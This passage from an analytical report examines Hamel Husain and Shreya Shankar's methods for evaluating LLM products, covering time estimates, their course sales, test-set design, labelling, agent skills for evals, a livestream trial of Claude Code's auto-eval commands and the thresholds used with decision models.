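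For one person working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, Shankar's estimate comes to about 38 hours, or 8% of the total, and Husain's comes to between 288 and 384 hours. Both can be true because they cover different work. Shankar estimated the time needed to set up and maintain evals. Husain compared evaluation to debugging, which developers do throughout a project and don't budget for separately, so his figure includes much of the everyday work of finding out why the product fails. Neither cited time records.

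Shankar's 30 minutes is best read as a minimum for a product that isn't changing much. New features, new kinds of customer or a new model can cause failures that the existing judges weren't built to find. People also need time to learn the method. Husain said on Chain of Thought that engineers without a background in statistics soon got stuck, for example on why repeatedly resampling the same labelled data can show how uncertain a judge's results are.

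Larger eval systems take more time. Anthropic reports that the team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, took three months to create evals that run its agent, try out the resulting apps in a browser and grade them with LLM judges. Anthropic also says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are enough to start. A team can therefore try the method for a few days without committing to a system like Bolt's, but it shouldn't promise its managers that 30 minutes a week will be enough after that.

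### The course

Husain and Shankar earn money from teaching people to write evals. Rachitsky said their course was the highest-grossing on Maven, a site that sells online classes. They described its contents and benefits near the end of his show. Husain also told Chain of Thought's listeners to take it, and the notes for his autumn episode of Vanishing Gradients included a 35% discount. He also sells consulting to companies whose AI products are in trouble.

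They therefore have a reason to present evals as a necessary skill that is too hard to learn alone but can be taught in a course. Husain's argument against ready-made metrics also suits a seller of training better than a seller of software. Listeners should be especially careful with claims that only the two of them can vouch for, such as the time estimates and how satisfied their students are.

The commercial interests of those who promote evals don't make their arguments wrong. Husain and Shankar explained most of their procedure in free interviews, and anyone with a spreadsheet can try it on their own product. Even though Sanyal's company sells evaluation software, he agreed with Husain about generic scores. Among the critics, Badam has a commercial interest too, since he also teaches an AI course on Maven, according to StationLM's summary of his interview with Rachitsky.

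## Talks on data science and automated evals in 2026

In early 2026 Husain gave a talk at PyAI Conf, a conference for Python programmers, about the data scientists and machine learning engineers who used to build AI products. He published an annotated version in March as *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026). For years, he wrote, companies could not ship AI without these specialists. Once anyone could rent a model from a provider, companies could leave them out. This unsettled the specialists he knew, and some decided that the only work that still mattered was training models at the big labs.

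Husain disagreed, writing, "Training models was never most of the job." He said most of it was testing how well a system handles new data, debugging unpredictable software, and designing good metrics, all of which a team still has to do when it pays to use another company's model. He gave examples rather than records of how data scientists spend their time, so "most" is his impression from a long career.

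### The harness argument

A harness is everything engineers put around a model to keep it on course, such as tests, specifications, logs and metrics. Husain's main example came from OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex worked on one software project for months. Tests and specifications constrained the agents, but Husain thought readers would miss that OpenAI also gave them access to logs, metrics and traces so they could detect when they were going wrong. He also cited a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which models make repeated changes to lower validation loss, a measure of error on data not used for training.

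Husain concluded that a large part of the harness is data science. His slide read "The Harness Is Data Science", with "A big part of it, anyways" in brackets underneath.

The examples support no more than the bracketed version. Programmers wrote tests and read logs long before language models. Karpathy's models also had a metric to lower from the start, while the makers of a leasing assistant must first decide what counts as a bad conversation. Husain's argument is stronger for products like the leasing assistant, where choosing the metric is most of the difficulty.

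He ended the talk by matching each eval task to an older practice:

| Eval task | Older name | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading traces and sorting failures | Exploratory data analysis | Looking through data before deciding what to measure |
| Checking an LLM judge against human labels | Model evaluation | Testing predictions against known answers |
| Building test sets from production data | Experimental design | Choosing cases that can answer the question |
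| Having experts label outputs | Data collection | Obtaining answers that people can trust |
| Monitoring the live product | Production machine learning | Watching for faults after release |

"The names changed, the work did not," he wrote. That is mostly right, but the comparison is weakest for judges. A bank can eventually check its predictions about which borrowers will repay, but an expert has to decide whether a leasing assistant should have handed over a call, and the expert's standards may drift.

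Husain was due to give the talk at QCon San Francisco, a conference for senior software engineers, on 17 November 2026. According to QCon's (2026) abstract, he planned to cover the same five pitfalls and argue that the harness determines whether teams succeed. In this abstract he counted labels, test sets and judges as parts of the harness, which makes it almost true by definition that much of the harness is data science.

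### Test data built from hypotheses

Husain had already warned about two of the five pitfalls, generic metrics and unchecked judges, in 2025. He added more on experimental design. He said most teams get their test data by asking a model to "Give me 50 test queries", which produces generic results. He would first look at real logs and form hypotheses about where the product fails, then use those hypotheses to choose which dimensions to vary, meaning the ways requests can differ. He would then have a model write examples, with some unusual cases added.

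Suppose a leasing company suspects from its logs that its assistant struggles with dates written in words and with requests split across several texts. The team could vary the task (book, move or cancel a tour), the date (figures or words) and the message (whole or split), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If a model writes four messages for each, in the style of real customers, the team has 48 tests. It can then compare results on the 24 with dates in words and the 24 with dates in figures. If the team only asked the model for 50 queries, it might get no split messages.

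Such a test set shows where the assistant fails but gives the wrong overall failure rate. Half the tests have dates in words, so if the assistant fails on 60% of those messages and 5% of the others, the measured failure rate is 32.5%. If only a tenth of real customers write dates that way, the true rate is 10.5%. To get the true rate, a team has to weight the results by how common each kind of message is in real use, or measure it on real traces.

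Husain's 2024 essay contains a prompt that looks similar to the one he later criticised, asking for 50 different instructions to Rechat's assistant, Lucy. But it covered only one feature, creating contacts, and Husain had divided Lucy into features and scenarios, which are equivalent to dimensions. Lucy also had too few users to supply logs.

Husain has become stricter about the order of work, but he has not reversed his position. He now wants a team to read real logs first whenever it has any. He would probably also fault the old prompt for asking only that the instructions be "different", without specifying how they should differ.

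Husain discussed metric design under the same pitfall. He repeated that a judge should pass or fail one narrow behaviour, and added that the team should be able to act on each metric and tie it to a business outcome.

### Labels and who should write them

Husain complained that most teams find labeling unglamorous and pass it to developers or an outside firm. He wanted experts in the product's field to do it, and the team to keep questioning the labels afterwards. His deeper reason was criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they review outputs. A manager who sees only summary scores misses the work that would have clarified the product's aims.

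He was less strict about involving developers in a July 2026 interview with Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI. He said they could take part, but a team should get the expert doing error analysis as fast as possible. He also described eval reviews in which he had to stop the team because the fault was obviously in the product. Often a user had asked something ambiguous and the application had passed it straight to the model. Arize gives the example of a coding agent told to "clean up the authentication service" without being told whether it may change the database. Anyone who marks down the resulting code is blaming the model, when the product should have asked the user about the database.

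Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know* (as of September 2026) tells reviewers to write down whatever makes the product less useful and leave the cause for later. For example, if a support agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should record it even if the agent had no way to get one. This suits experts who know nothing about the code. Because the resulting failure count measures the whole product, a team that reads it as a score for the model may replace a model that was working well.

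Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that software engineers can do all this themselves and that businesses seldom value it. Others stressed in reply that labelling takes skill.

Husain has in effect conceded the first objection, because in 2024 he told engineers that they could become good at evals in four to six weeks. He shows that teams need the skill, but not that they need to hire data scientists. The skill is still more than clerical, because a reviewer has to notice when a polite, accurate reply has lost the company a tenant. A good programmer who knows nothing about leasing may well miss that.

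The objection about business is harder for him to answer. By his own account, predictive modelling was the best-paid part of a data scientist's work, and companies later gave it to a separate, newly named job. If most of the work was reading data and designing metrics, employers were already paying less for most of it. He cited no figures on pay or hiring to suggest that this has changed. The guide advises people with sceptical managers to stop selling "evals" and show what they found by reading the data. Husain and Shankar think "we caught 47 issues before users saw them" will persuade more people than an abstract case for testing.

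### What Husain would hand to an agent

The last pitfall in the talk was automating too much. Husain said models can write the routine code for evals but "cannot look at the data for you", again because of criteria drift. He repeated the argument at the Arize Observe conference, where, according to Arize's summary, he said that Claude can't read your mind.

Husain and Shankar (2026) had nevertheless just released a free set of skills on 2 March, in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. Skills are written instructions that a coding agent follows for a particular kind of task. One has the agent audit a team's existing evals and rank the problems by severity. In the suggested prompt, separate agents each examine one area and a main agent combines their findings. Other skills have the agent write judge prompts, check judges against human labels, or create test inputs from combinations of dimensions,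 much as in the leasing example. The error discovery skill has the agent build a screen for reading traces, choose a varied sample and organise the notes, which the reviewer still writes. Husain and Shankar warned that the audit catches common problems but is not a complete solution.

In their August appearance on Peter Yang's podcast, they showed why they keep a person there by auditing the evals he had built for a skill that helps produce his show. Yang had plenty of what they called top-down evals, which are rules set in advance, such as a limit of 240 to 330 characters for each takeaway. He had almost no bottom-up evals, which come from comparing the AI's drafts with his own final edits. They advised him to compare the drafts and edits from at least a dozen past interviews before turning any failure into an eval, because an agent can easily write a rule about length but needs Yang's edits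 to learn why he cut a sentence.

By September the guide explained how to divide the reading between a person and an agent. The agent groups the traces and picks a varied pool of about 100. The person then writes notes on at least the first 30 without help, because the agent's early guesses could bias them. After that, the agent searches the rest of the pool for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They continue until new traces stop changing the list.

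This is a change from 2025, when Husain and Shankar told people to read at least 100 traces themselves. They still recommend reviewing 100, but now say nobody has to go through them all in order. Reading fewer makes rare faults easier to miss. If a fault affects 3% of conversations, a random 30 will contain no example of it about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a random 100. A varied sample should improve those odds, though an agent told to look for failures like the ones already described may miss a new kind. A team could check for this by having someone read a few dozen of the traces in which the agent found nothing. Husain and Shankar give no such comparison for their choice of 30.

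### The test of Anthropic's tool

Husain discussed fully automating evals in his post "Do Automated Evals Work?" on 11 July 2026. That September, Anthropic added commands to Claude Code that build evals, check the graders and then improve an application against them. Husain and Isaac Flath tried the commands on a livestream, using traces from an apartment leasing assistant. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes what happened.

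Claude began by listing possible failures and asking which to turn into an eval. It recommended the rules for transferring calls. Husain and Flath hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem or an important one. They accepted the recommendation because they thought a typical user would.

Claude then put long conversations into text files and asked them to report any wrong labels in a separate chat. They found this silly because a coding agent could build a proper screen for reviewing the labels, and they eventually told Claude to build one. Later, Claude showed them totals and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't answer without seeing the cases.

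The finished eval combined four checks: whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once, whether it talked between the caller's consent and the transfer, whether it talked during or after the transfer, and whether it described the software's workings aloud. Husain thought that only the confirmation check needed an LLM judge and that ordinary code could handle the rest. A call passed only if it passed all four checks, so a 66% pass rate could mean that one check fails on a third of calls or that each fails independently on a tenth of them. The team would need the separate results to know what to fix.

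Even so, Husain was impressed by how many problems the tool had found on its own, including faults in human handoffs, formatting and voice calls. He wrote that other automated approaches, including those in his July post, could not find such issues. He called this the strongest performance he had seen from a "one-shot" approach, in which the agent searches for problems in a single pass. He still decided not to use it yet. He preferred the skills he had made with Shankar, and he expected the tool to change soon because its author had welcomed the criticism.

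The livestream covered one product, and Husain didn't report how many problems the tool missed or how many of its findings were false. It still counts against part of the 2025 case, when Shankar said that a model asked to find errors in a trace usually replies that the trace looks good. By September 2026 a model was finding faulty handoffs, the kind of failure Husain had chosen for his judge because identifying it takes judgement. The argument about priorities still holds. Claude could list plausible failures, but Husain and Flath had no basis for choosing one until they had read the conversations and thought about what the leasing company needed.

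In 2025 he also objected to only some kinds of automation. The event page for *10 Things I Hate About Evals with Hamel Husain* listed "automating away the wrong things" among teams' mistakes, and that September he let Claude group his notes on air. Over the following year he also let agents do the sampling and much of the searching. He still left it to people to write the first notes, judge each suggestion and choose what to fix.

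### Decision models

In October Husain turned to decision models, a cheaper way to run evals once a team has chosen them. A decision model makes one narrow judgement, such as whether a support ticket is urgent, and returns a short structured answer with a confidence value. In *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, Kerner (2026) traces the rush of interest in these models to 15 September, when TypeSafe AI launched one called Jev.

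In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) compared six decision models as low-cost alternatives to LLM judges. They had noticed people treating any score above 0.50 as a failure without checking whether that threshold suited the task. Suppose 10 traces in 100 contain a bad handoff. At 0.50, a model might flag 5 traces, 4 of them correctly, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. At 0.30, it might flag 12, 8 of them correctly, which lowers precision to 67% but doubles recall to 80%. If a missed handoff loses a tenant and a false alarm takes a minute to read, the lower threshold is better. The team should then confirm the threshold on labelled traces that were not used to choose it.

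Husain and Saha also asked whether the scores can serve as probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the traces scored near 0.8 are real failures. A threshold can work without calibration, as long as bad traces tend to score higher than good ones, but a team needs calibration to estimate the number of failures from the scores alone. Cheap scoring could let a team check every conversation instead of a weekly sample, though only for failures somebody has already described.
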